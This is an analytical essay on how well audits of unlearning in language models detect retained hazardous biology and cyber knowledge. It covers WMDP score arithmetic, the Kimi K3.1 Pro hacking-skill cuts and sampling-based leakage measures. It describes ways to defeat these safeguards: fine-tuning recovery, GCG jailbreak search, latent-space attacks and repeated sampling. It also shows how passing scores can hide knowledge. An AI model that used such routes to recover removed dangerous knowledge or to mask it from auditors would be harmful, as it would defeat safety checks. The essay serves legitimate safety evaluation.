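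The recoveries may be partly recall rather than reinvention. Zhao and colleagues note that unlearning does not guarantee full removal, and after one model had "unlearned" Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths, more than a quarter of its answers to test questions still disclosed something about the algorithm. The nine failures come from small models, so they are weak evidence of what the best current models could reinvent. Programming also favours reinvention because running the code shows at once whether an attempt worked.

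*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives another reason to suspect recall. It argues that reasoning at length improves a model's answers mainly by helping it retrieve facts it has already stored, not by deriving new ones. If so, an auditor who sees a supposedly removed fact reappear after a long chain of reasoning should first suspect that the developer never removed it. For safety purposes, the fact has survived whether the model recalled or deduced it, but the repair depends on which happened. Better unlearning can fix incomplete removal, but it can't stop a deduction unless it also removes some of the premises.

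### Knowledge that is available elsewhere

A leaked medical record does harm because it was secret. But much of the knowledge behind weapons is in textbooks, and a model that repeats a textbook gives someone planning misuse little they couldn't have found themselves. An auditor should therefore give less weight to an item that anyone can look up, although a model may still help by explaining what the textbook assumes its readers know. Bogen and colleagues leave open whether such help is much better than what a search engine provides.

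Public knowledge also has the opposite effect on the items that are *not* public. Each step that a user can find elsewhere is one that the model need not supply. With ten steps that each survive independently at 10%, the risk changes as follows:

| Steps the user needs from the model | Chance that the model can supply them all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10% |

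In the last row, the long chain has become a single item, so the privacy argument fully applies again. The same removal can protect well against a novice but poorly against a graduate student. Companies' own risk thresholds take this difference in expertise into account. Bogen and colleagues quote a version of OpenAI's safety framework that defines high risk partly by whether a model would let someone with only basic training in a relevant field create a biological or chemical threat.

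### A capability is more than a list of facts

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) call privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. They argue that a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, and that a harmful capability can arise from pieces that are all harmless. Someone who knows basic programming concepts well enough can put together an attack on software. A model could therefore do the same even after losing every item on the auditor's list of dangerous facts.

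The sources of a capability are also hard to isolate in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an attempt to keep medical capabilities out of a model while preserving its biology capabilities. The medical capabilities were a stand-in for dangerous ones that only larger models would show. The results suggest that models learn capabilities from short passages within otherwise harmless documents. If so, a filter that removes whole documents must either miss some of these passages or discard a lot of harmless text.

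An auditor can respond by testing whether the model completes a whole task instead of whether it knows each fact. This catches knowledge that is harmless in pieces but dangerous in combination. It also scores a ten-step chain as one item, so the auditor no longer has to guess the correlation between steps. But whole tasks take longer to write and grade, so the auditor can test fewer of them.

### What removal can do as a policy tool

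Because of these differences, Bogen and colleagues question unlearning as a way to meet legal and policy goals. They distinguish two aims that people often confuse: removing the influence of particular data and preventing particular outputs. If a law requires a company to delete someone's data, retraining without that data may satisfy it, regardless of what the new model can infer. A rule against helping people build weapons concerns outputs, and retraining can't guarantee that the model won't give such help.

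The boundary of what to remove is also unclear. A developer can try to remove the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but high school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that knows no chemistry. Even after a successful removal, a user can paste the missing information into a prompt and ask the model to reason about it. And no change to a model controls what people do with its harmless answers.

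Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should expect reasonable efforts from developers, not perfect results, and should treat unlearning as one tool among several, such as output filters and rules on acceptable use. Their conceptual argument shows that removal can't guarantee safety, but how much it reduces risk is an empirical question. Developers of open-weight models can't enforce such filters and rules, so the safety of those models depends more on the removal itself.

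### When the average should decide, and when the tail

Which number an auditor should rely on depends on how the surviving knowledge would do harm:

| How harm arises | What should decide |
|---|---|
| One item is enough, and the user can't get it elsewhere | The tail: the most exposed item |
| Harm takes many steps, and they survive independently | The average, if the user knows few of the steps |
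| Harm takes many steps, and they tend to survive together | The tail, counted over whole chains |
| Many similar tasks each add a little harm | The average |
| Many tasks add a little harm, and a few add a great deal | Both, with the severe tasks reported separately |

Moonshot's hacking test probably belongs in the last row. If most of the software flaws in the test are about equally serious, the drop in the overall score fairly summarizes how much less an attacker gains. If a few would let an attacker into a power grid or a hospital network, the company should report those separately, much as the WMDP paper separately checked some especially hazardous questions.

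The third row is the hardest to put into practice. To count whole chains, the auditor needs an ordered list of the steps in each chain, with the substitutes for each step. For a biological weapon, that list would be close to the manual that Li and colleagues took care not to publish.

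## How many dangerous items can a passing benchmark score hide?

An auditor who has no list of whole chains has to use questions about separate facts. For biology, these usually come from WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, and a removal counts as a success when the model scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues do not calculate how many items a model could still know at such a score, but the number can be worked out from the number of questions and the number of answer options.

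### The arithmetic of guessing

A model that guesses at random gets 1,273 × 0.25 ≈ 318 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,273 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 15. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of failing such a model, the highest passing score is 344 correct answers, or 27.0%.

Suppose instead that the model knows *k* answers for certain and guesses the rest. Its average is then

*k* + (1,273 − *k*) × 0.25 ≈ 318 + 0.75*k*

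Each item the model can still answer adds only 0.75 to its average score, because random guessing would get that item right a quarter of the time anyway. With 34 such items, the average score is just under 344, so the model passes about half the time.

| Items the model knows for certain | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 34 | 52% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 68 | 5% |

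The auditor can be 95% sure of detecting retained knowledge only if the model retains 68 or more items. A single retained item raises the expected score by 0.06 percentage points, which is too little for any pass mark to detect.

Checking the correct answers by hand doesn't help much either. If a model knows 34 items and gets 344 right, about 310 of its correct answers are lucky guesses. In membership inference terms, a four-option question has a false positive rate of 25%, whereas privacy researchers ask for 0.1% or less before drawing conclusions about an individual record.

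On a test with *N* four-option questions, a model can still know about 0.95 × √*N* of the items and pass half the time. For the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, that is 42 items. Four times as many questions would double the number of items a passing score can hide but halve their share of the test. A longer test is therefore better if the harm depends on the share of knowledge that survives, but no better if any one item is enough to cause harm. Averaging over many items also hid the exposed record in "name and shame".

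### Converting published scores

The formula also works backwards. If a model either knows an answer for certain or guesses blindly, then

share of items known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

The table applies this to the published results for RMU and for CUT, the method in the first version of the WMDP paper. Like RMU, CUT pushes the model's activations on hazardous text in a chosen direction, but it derives that direction from the difference between prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism".

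| Model, method and subject | Score before | Score after | Share known before | Share known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 52% | 8.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 25% | 4.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT, biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 54% | 5.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 24% | 0% |
| Yi-34B, CUT, biology | 76.3% | 30.9% | 68% | 7.9% |
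| Yi-34B, CUT, cybersecurity | 45.8% | 29.2% | 28% | 5.6% |

RMU's 31.2% on biology corresponds to about 105 fully known items, down from about 657, though luck in guessing means the number could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 144. The percentages are near random, as Li and colleagues say of CUT's scores, but 31.2% is five standard deviations above what blind guessing produces on 1,273 questions, so either some knowledge survived or the model was not guessing blindly.

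Only the 24.9% score in the table would pass the test against chance. With about 2,000 questions, a model with that score could still know up to about 40 of the answers.

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where the probes did only slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was no longer easy to reach, but probe accuracy is also an average over questions and can hide a few items in the same way.

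The other check tested individual items. The researchers took one biology and one cybersecurity question, reworded them until the original Yi-34B refused to answer, and ran GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for text to add to the prompt. The original model gave the answer after fewer than 50 search steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computation. The test was severe, but it covered only two items. If the shares in the table are right, there is about an 87% chance that two questions picked at random would include none of the surviving items.

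### From no items to several hundred

All these conversions assume that the model knows each item completely or not at all, but a model can also know an item partially. If it can rule out one wrong option out of four, its chance of guessing right rises from one in four to one in three, which adds an average of a twelfth of a correct answer per question. RMU's 31.2% could therefore come from 105 fully known items, or from no fully known items and 947 on which the model can rule out one wrong option, although the first model would be much more useful to an attacker.

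Errors in the other direction are worse for the auditor. Suppose that unlearning has pushed the model away from the truth on some items, so that it picks a wrong letter every time. Each such item lowers the expected score by 0.25, and three of them cancel one item that the model knows for certain:

| Items known for certain | Items always answered wrongly | Items guessed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
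| 0 | 0 | 1,273 | 25% |
| 34 | 102 | 1,137 | 25% |
| 100 | 300 | 873 | 25% |
| 318 | 955 | 0 | 25% |

The last row gives the true upper limit, since a score of exactly 25% is compatible with 318 fully retained items, a quarter of the benchmark. Nobody has shown an unlearned language model in that state, and it would be a strange coincidence. The milder rows are more plausible, because Hayes and colleagues found both under-unlearned and over-unlearned images in the same image classifiers, and many unlearning methods work by making the right answer less probable. The earlier limit of 34 hidden items therefore holds only if the model guesses at random on the items it no longer knows, which an unlearned model may not do.

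### A rule that knows no biology scores 46%

Scores can also be too high. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right. This may be because question writers tend to add qualifications to a correct answer to make it strictly true. Under the conversion formula, a score of 46% corresponds to 356 known items, although anyone could get that score without reading the questions.

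If a model has picked up such habits, 25% is the wrong baseline for ignorance. A model that never learned the biology but tends to pick the longest option could score well above 31%, so RMU's result looks suspiciously low. RMU disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, which may remove its test-taking habits along with its knowledge. Losing those habits makes the removal look more successful but doesn't protect against misuse.

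To try to strengthen their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the WMDP biology papers with false content, then trained on the result. This often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false papers shouldn't teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that biology-like text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Whatever the reason, the higher scores did not reflect knowledge gained from the papers.

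### What the letter leaves out

Standard scoring records only the model's most probable letter, not anything it might have written afterward. Suppose a question asks which of four reagents a procedure needs. A model could choose the wrong reagent but, when asked to explain, describe the rest of the procedure correctly. The benchmark would count this as ignorance. Models also sometimes pick the right option when they could not produce it unprompted, because choosing from four options is easier. A single answer per question may not be enough, whether the question is multiple-choice or open-ended.

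The items also differ greatly in how much they matter. Li and colleagues say that some areas of the biology set consist mainly of things an unskilled person could find through routine online searches. O'Brien and colleagues print sample questions, including one on what attributes make a bioterrorist agent effective and another on which viral vector can deliver genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells, a fact that gene therapy researchers use. If the 34 hidden items were all of this sort, leaving them in the model would hardly matter, but the score would be the same if they were the few that nobody can look up.

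The material developers train a model to forget also doesn't fully match what the benchmark tests. For biology, the forget corpus includes the papers that the question writers used, so most questions should have a source in it. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for documents on the benchmark's topics and kept the most relevant passages, so some of the 1,987 questions may have no counterpart there. If a model still answers a cybersecurity question correctly, unlearning could have failed, or the passages might not have covered that point. Auditors would have trouble distinguishing these explanations for biology too because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, the benchmark's makers did not publish which question came from which paper.

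### Repairing the test

O'Brien and colleagues built two cleaner versions of WMDP-Bio. For the first, they showed three other language models the answer options without the question and discarded the 405 questions that all three still got right, which left 868 of the 1,273. If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions, so the 405 discarded questions show how common shortcuts are in the original.

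The second version, with 1,076 questions, is a cloze test. The tester never shows the model the four options together, so it can't compare them or look for the odd one out. Instead, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The researchers dropped questions that make no sense in this form, such as those whose answer is "all of the above".

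They scored one model trained on unfiltered text and four trained on filtered text. Training had a long main phase and a shorter final phase with more scientific material. For the filtered models, each phase used either the strict filter ("keywords") or the one with a classifier ("classifier"). The item counts below come from applying the conversion formula to the published scores.

| Filter in main phase, final phase | Score on 868 questions | Equivalent known items | Cloze score on 1,076 questions | Equivalent known items |
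|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 208 | 36.3% | 163 |
| Keywords, keywords | 35.4% | 120 | 24.4% | 0 |
| Keywords, classifier | 34.0% | 104 | 26.8% | 25 |
| Classifier, classifier | 35.3% | 119 | 25.7% | 11 |
| Classifier, keywords | 36.8% | 136 | 25.2% | 3 |

If the pass mark were set relative to chance, a model would pass either test by scoring below about 27%. All four filtered models would fail on the 868 multiple-choice questions and pass on the cloze test. The format also changes the ranking of safeguards. Circuit breaking, which trains an existing model to scramble its activations on harmful text, did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze test.

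Leftover shortcuts probably explain some of the difference between the two tests, since a fourth model may find a shortcut in a question where three others couldn't. An experiment with latent-space attacks also suggests this. The researchers altered the models' internal activations so that they answered 32 practice questions correctly, then checked whether the same alteration helped on the rest. It helped on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test, and the researchers speculate that it had taught the models general tricks for multiple choice.

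But some of the difference could be real knowledge that lets the model recognise an answer without being able to produce it. Such knowledge is less useful to most people, though someone who has narrowed a problem to a few candidates could use the model to identify the one that works. The multiple-choice result is the relevant one for that user.

The repairs also remove questions, which matters more for a worst-case audit than for an average. The 868-question version no longer tests the other 405 items. The three models may have answered some of these from knowledge, because a true statement among three false ones is recognisable without the question. Discarding them makes the average more accurate but leaves the auditor knowing nothing about them individually. Neither version does much to reduce the effect of guessing. By the square-root rule, a model that still knew 28 items would pass half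 the time on the first version, as would a model that knew 31 on the second.

A model that has to name a protein without seeing any options will rarely be right by luck, so a correct free-form answer is evidence that the model knows that item. The remaining uncertainty comes from grading. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, a model that knows nothing scores about 13 of 1,273, and a model that knows roughly 6 items would pass half the time, compared with 34 items under multiple choice. The auditor could also read all 19 accepted answers and find the 6 known items, which can't be done with 344 correct multiple-choice letters. Free-form questions take more work to grade, and O'Brien and colleagues had a good reason to avoid them because their models had no training as chatbots.

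### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues respond to the complaint that WMDP contains the wrong questions. While writing the biology questions, they set aside 122 that experts considered too sensitive to publish. They later tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these private questions before and after unlearning with CUT. Both times, each model was about as accurate on them as on the public questions. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

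This is the best evidence that the benchmark measures something relevant. It also answers the worry that unlearning removed the knowledge in the public questions but left the more dangerous knowledge next to it untouched. If that happened at all, it was on too small a scale to show in the averages.

On 122 questions, blind guessing has a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points, so "about the same accuracy" is a loose statement. A model that still knew about 10 of the items would pass a test against chance half the time. The public score did not show that all the knowledge was gone either. If Yi-34B's score on the withheld questions matched its public 30.9%, the conversion formula gives about 10 known items out of 122. Experts thought these questions too dangerous to print, so ten surviving items would be more serious here than in a set of questions about publicly known history.

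Matching averages also don't show which knowledge survives. Scores on two sets can both fall from 76% to 31% even if what survives is harmless background in one and a decisive step in the other. To learn whether the hazardous items are gone, someone with access to the private set would have to check the 122 items one by one. That is feasible with so few, and a developer would learn more from it than from the comparison of averages.

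### When almost everything is still there

A passing score can hide nearly all of the original knowledge, rather than the small remainder discussed so far, if the model still stores that knowledge but can't access it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which doesn't teach about biological weapons and which a company might well use to adapt a model to its own needs. The models with circuit breaking alone soon regained their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

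The two kinds of model had looked about equally safe before, though circuit breaking had looked better on the 868 questions. For an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune, this difference matters more than a few points of accuracy.

The researchers then fine-tuned on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as any earlier safeguard in the comparison. Such an attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so a small group could carry it out.

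Filtering has its own weakness, which a closed-book test can't reveal. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, since they could still read and reason about material they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues add that this weakness matters less when people could find the information themselves.

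All of these are still average scores from before and after each attack, so they show how much knowledge an attack recovers but not which items it recovers first.

### Damage that averages hide

Developers also have to show that removal leaves harmless knowledge intact, and they use averages for this too. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues broke the result down by subject and found that college biology and college computer science were largely unharmed, but virology and computer security dropped steeply, losing material they describe as introductory.

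MMLU has 57 subjects. If each counted equally and a model's accuracy on two of them fell from 55% to 25%, the level of random guessing, its average would drop by about one point. That would look like a small general decline, but if virology were one of the two subjects, the model would be useless to a virology student.

The reason may be CUT's retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and gave the method no way to learn to tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets specific to biology and cybersecurity, but found that the method worked better with text unlike the material it had to forget. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the general damage.

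Later audits can miss the same loss because of how they are designed. To check for harm to ordinary biology, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with what they wanted to remove. Including them would have counted intended effects as damage, but leaving them out means the check skips the subjects where harmless knowledge was most likely to be lost. A tail-first audit would list the harmless items closest to the targeted knowledge and test them separately.

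Averages can also mislead about methods that fail. LLMU, one of the older methods Li and colleagues tried, left Zephyr-7B with 59.5% on the biology questions, barely below the original model's score, but the model's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00. Comparing the two averages was enough to reveal the problem here because the damage was widespread.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing 9.5 points

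Moonshot's October 2026 release raises the same questions about a skill instead of a set of facts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives more detail than the headline figures. Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

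The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeds if it makes the program run code of the attacker's choosing. In both of Moonshot's percentages, 90.5% without the cuts and 81.0% with them, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts.

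Maier calls the effect of the cuts modest. How modest depends on a number that his account doesn't give, the size of the test. The published percentages offer a clue. Constantin also reports a score of 85.7% on the same test for the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Together with Kimi K3's 33.3%, that makes four figures, and the smallest test that fits them all has 21 tasks:

| Model | Reported score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
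|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

This is an inference and may be wrong, because tests of 42 or 210 tasks would also fit. If it is right, the removal made a difference of only two tasks. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much, in that direction, about one time in three. With 210 tasks, the same percentages would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

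The comparison with DeepSeek's model matters because Moonshot justified the cuts by saying that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own 21-task test, the cuts took K3.1 Pro from one task ahead of DeepSeek's existing open model to one task behind it.

Counting success within three attempts is sensible, since an attacker can also try again, but it makes a lost skill harder to tell from a less reliable one. If all tasks were equally hard, a drop from 90.5% to 81% within three attempts would correspond to a drop from about 54% to about 43% per attempt. Alternatively, the released model may have lost two tasks completely and kept the others as they were. An attacker can make up for lower reliability by trying more times. Retrying with this model wouldn't recover two lost tasks, but the other 17 flaws would be as easy to exploit as before.

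Hacking also involves more than exploiting known flaws. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests of the earlier Kimi K3 that covered both exploit development and wider offensive operations, with 95% confidence intervals for the exploit scores. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to break into. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's closed model from June on three new ranges. It was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed the hardest range.

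That result makes it hard to describe K3.1 Pro as a model without dangerous hacking skills. The cuts may still have had some effect, because AISI compared the released model with other companies' models, not with the uncut version. Only Moonshot can make that comparison. Moonshot could settle most of these doubts by publishing one line per task, giving the severity of the flaw and the number of successful attempts by each version, without naming any vulnerabilities.

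## Can an item be called removed after one answer?

Moonshot gave its model three attempts at each task. Most unlearning tests allow only one, usually with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Chatbots normally sample instead, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An item that looks removed in the test can therefore still appear in a chatbot's answers.

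Suppose an auditor asks an unlearned model for an author's name, and the model assigns a probability of 60% to one false name, 30% to the true name and 10% to another false name. Greedy decoding produces the first false name every time, however often the auditor asks, but plain sampling produces the true name three times in ten.

Two common settings, temperature and top-p, change these odds. A temperature below 1 favours the more probable tokens (each probability is raised to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaled). At a temperature of 0.2, the true name has only a 3% chance per attempt, but 64 attempts still have an 86% chance of producing it at least once. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens that together reach a given total probability. With a top-p of 0.2, only the first false name is left, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding.

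### One wrong token in fifty

In a longer answer, one wrong token can keep the model from giving the rest of a text it could otherwise reproduce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave the model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text and compared its continuation with the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right. At the next position, the correct token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding took a different one and did not return to the original text. If it had taken the correct token there, it would have reproduced the whole passage. With sampling, the model produced all 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

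If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron email passages from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with a very large number of attempts extracted up to 9.04%. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) estimate that greedy methods leave about 90% of partly memorised data unexplored, because the model ranks the correct token below first place at a few positions.

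Greedy decoding can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. A passage it extracts may have a low probability under sampling, so someone who asks only a few times may never see it. For Pythia 2.8B, a user needed more than 17 attempts per passage before the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the share that greedy decoding extracted.

### Putting a limit on the next answer

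Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled many answers to the same question, usually 1,024, instead of relying on one, and derived a statistical guarantee from the sample. In the simplest case, each answer either leaks the fact or doesn't. The auditor counts the leaks and computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest leak probability compatible with that count at the chosen confidence level. If 10 of 1,024 answers leak, the observed rate is 1.0% and the bound at 99% confidence is about 2.0%. The bound is slightly above zero even when no answers leak.

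For graded scores, such as the share of wording an answer has in common with the truth, they use a different bound:

probability that the next answer scores above *x* ≤ share of sampled answers above *x* + √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2*n*)

Here α is the permitted risk of error. With 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, the last term is 4.7 percentage points, so the bound cannot fall below 4.7%. The bound is this loose because it holds for every threshold *x* at once. An auditor who fixes one threshold before sampling can count every answer above it as a leak and use the tighter Clopper-Pearson bound.

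They applied the first bound to a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned Harry Potter. Greedy decoding revealed none of the answers, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%. With 1,024 answers, a bound that high means that roughly 8% or more of them contained the keyword that counted as a leak. There was no version of Llama 2 that had never read about Harry Potter, so it is unclear how many of those keywords a model could have produced by chance.

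Scholten and colleagues propose a quicker score for use during development, the mean leakage plus twice its standard deviation. This score can mislead on single items. A fact that leaks half the time scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is higher than the 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 for a fact that leaks every time.

To reduce leaks, Scholten and colleagues train the model to be more certain of its answers on forgotten topics and lower the temperature to zero whenever it is confident. Both steps make the answers vary less, which helps only if the one remaining answer reveals none of the forgotten information. Anyone who has the model's weights can also raise the temperature again. As the researchers acknowledge, all these bounds apply to one fixed wording of a question.

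### leak@k

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what an attacker gains by asking the same question several times. If S₁ to Sₖ are the leakage scores, from 0 to 1, of *k* independent answers to the same question, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

This is the expected score of the most revealing of the *k* answers. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, it equals the chance of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

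The obvious way to estimate it is to draw *k* answers and take the highest score. This is right on average but noisy, so Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number *n* and average over every possible group of *k* among them. If *c* of the *n* answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak. For graded scores, they repeat the calculation at every threshold and combine the results.

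The tests used 200 answers per question, which gives steady estimates when results are pooled across questions. For one method on TOFU's 400 questions, repeating the whole procedure 25 times gave a standard deviation of at most 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for a single question is coarse. At *k* = 128, it is 0 if none of the 200 answers leaks, 64% if one does and 87% if two do.

### The same average, different questions

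Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and counted an answer as a leak if a separate language model judged that it implied the correct answer. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, would have been a poor guide because an answer that gave an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction still scored 0.8 out of 1.

After unlearning with NPO, the model leaked 19.0% of the answers under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling at temperature 1. The two averages suggest that the choice of decoding hardly matters, but the individual questions behaved quite differently:

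| Questions, by greedy result | Share of questions | Leak rate, greedy | Leak rate, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Leaking | 19% | 100% | 62.4% |

The changes in the two rows nearly cancel. An auditor who called the items in the first group removed after one greedy answer would have been wrong, on average, about one in nine sampled answers.

The results for repeated sampling at temperature 1, with no top-p limit, look alarming at first. GradDiff trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set at the same time. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, sets priorities between forgetting and retaining instead of adding the two aims together. RULE-GradDiff applies RULE, the team's own procedure, after GradDiff.

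| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.830 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained baseline | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

(The GradDiff row comes from an appendix that labels it RULE-GradDiff, but its numbers match the paper's other results for plain GradDiff.)

### Lucky guesses

The retrained baseline never saw the 20 forgotten authors, yet at least one of its 128 answers was correct for 62% of the questions. It had no knowledge of the authors to leak, so those correct answers must have been guesses. Much of what the measure counts as leakage in the other rows must therefore also be guessing, and BLUR-NPO's 55% is below the baseline's rate.

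*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the same surprising result for TOFU's retrained model, which often answered correctly even where the answer seemed hard to infer. The paper suggests that the forgotten authors may resemble the retained ones. GPT-4 generated all 200 authors, and some questions, such as those about an author's genre or gender identity, have only a few likely answers.

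Grading errors add up in the same way. If the judging model accepts 0.5% of false answers, independently each time, a model that is never right will still appear to leak on 47% of the questions when it answers each one 128 times.

One question in the news half of MUSE asks for the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666, to the town of Hel. Under greedy decoding, three unlearned models produced irrelevant text. The most revealing of 64 sampled answers from each contained the correct number, 669, but so did the retrained model's. The question mentions 666, so 669 is a plausible guess. In other examples, the retrained model also gave the number of jobs Vodafone planned to cut (11,000) and the amount of data hackers stole from a Russian arms maker (100 gigabytes). Leakage on MUSE-News rose with *k* for every method tested, but these cases make it hard to say how much of the rise came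 from memory.

Luck matters much less when the answer is long. As a control, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tried to make Pythia 2.8B produce 50-token passages from emails it had not trained on. Practically none had a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 attempts. The control emails came from a spam collection and may have been harder to predict than the Enron emails, but a verbatim match of that length is strong evidence of memory, unlike a correct genre name.

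An auditor therefore needs to know, for each item, how often a model that never learned it gives the right answer. With invented rates, the comparison with the unlearned model might look like this:

| Item | Unlearned, one answer | Retrained, one answer | Unlearned, 128 answers | Retrained, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre of author 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Genre of author 2 | 60% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
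| Full name of author 3 | 5% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 1.3% |

The model has forgotten the first item and remembers the other two. For the genre of author 2, this shows only in the single-answer rates, because with 128 answers both models are certain to give the right genre at least once. For the name of author 3, the difference is clear in the 128-answer rates, but a handful of answers would probably miss it. Drawing more samples per question always helps, but raising *k* does not always improve the test.

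For dangerous knowledge this comparison is hard to make, because few auditors have a model trained from scratch on filtered text.

### The two models after 128 answers

Repeated sampling distinguishes the hypothetical models A and B. Both have an average leak rate of 2% over 100 items, but A leaks every item 2% of the time, while B always leaks the same two items.

| Answers per item | Model A, average leak@k | Model B, average leak@k |
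|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 8 | 15% | 2% |
| 32 | 48% | 2% |
| 128 | 92% | 2% |

A developer who compared the two at *k* = 128 would release model B. That may be the right choice if the attacker can ask each question many times and check the answers, since model A would then leak almost everything. But the score doesn't show which two items B leaks. leak@k takes the worst answer to each question and then averages over questions, so it can still hide the worst questions, which is the same fault that privacy researchers found in accuracy.

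The shape of the curve contains more information than its last value. If many items each leak occasionally, the curve climbs steeply with *k*. If it stays flat above zero, some items leak every time and the others never do. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a developer publishes only leak@128, but the leak rate for each item would show the difference without the curve.

### RMU and NPO on dangerous knowledge

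With repeated sampling on the WMDP biology questions, RMU's multiple-choice score rose with *k* when sampling was highly random, while NPO's stayed at 26% for every *k* and every setting.

Neither curve is good evidence of how much knowledge a model retains. A model that picks at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, so guessing alone would produce a rising score. NPO's flat line could come from a model that, like model B, always gets the same quarter of the questions right, or from one that always picks the same letter. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the flat line to forgetting so aggressive that the model can no longer choose sensibly. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the original 12.4%.

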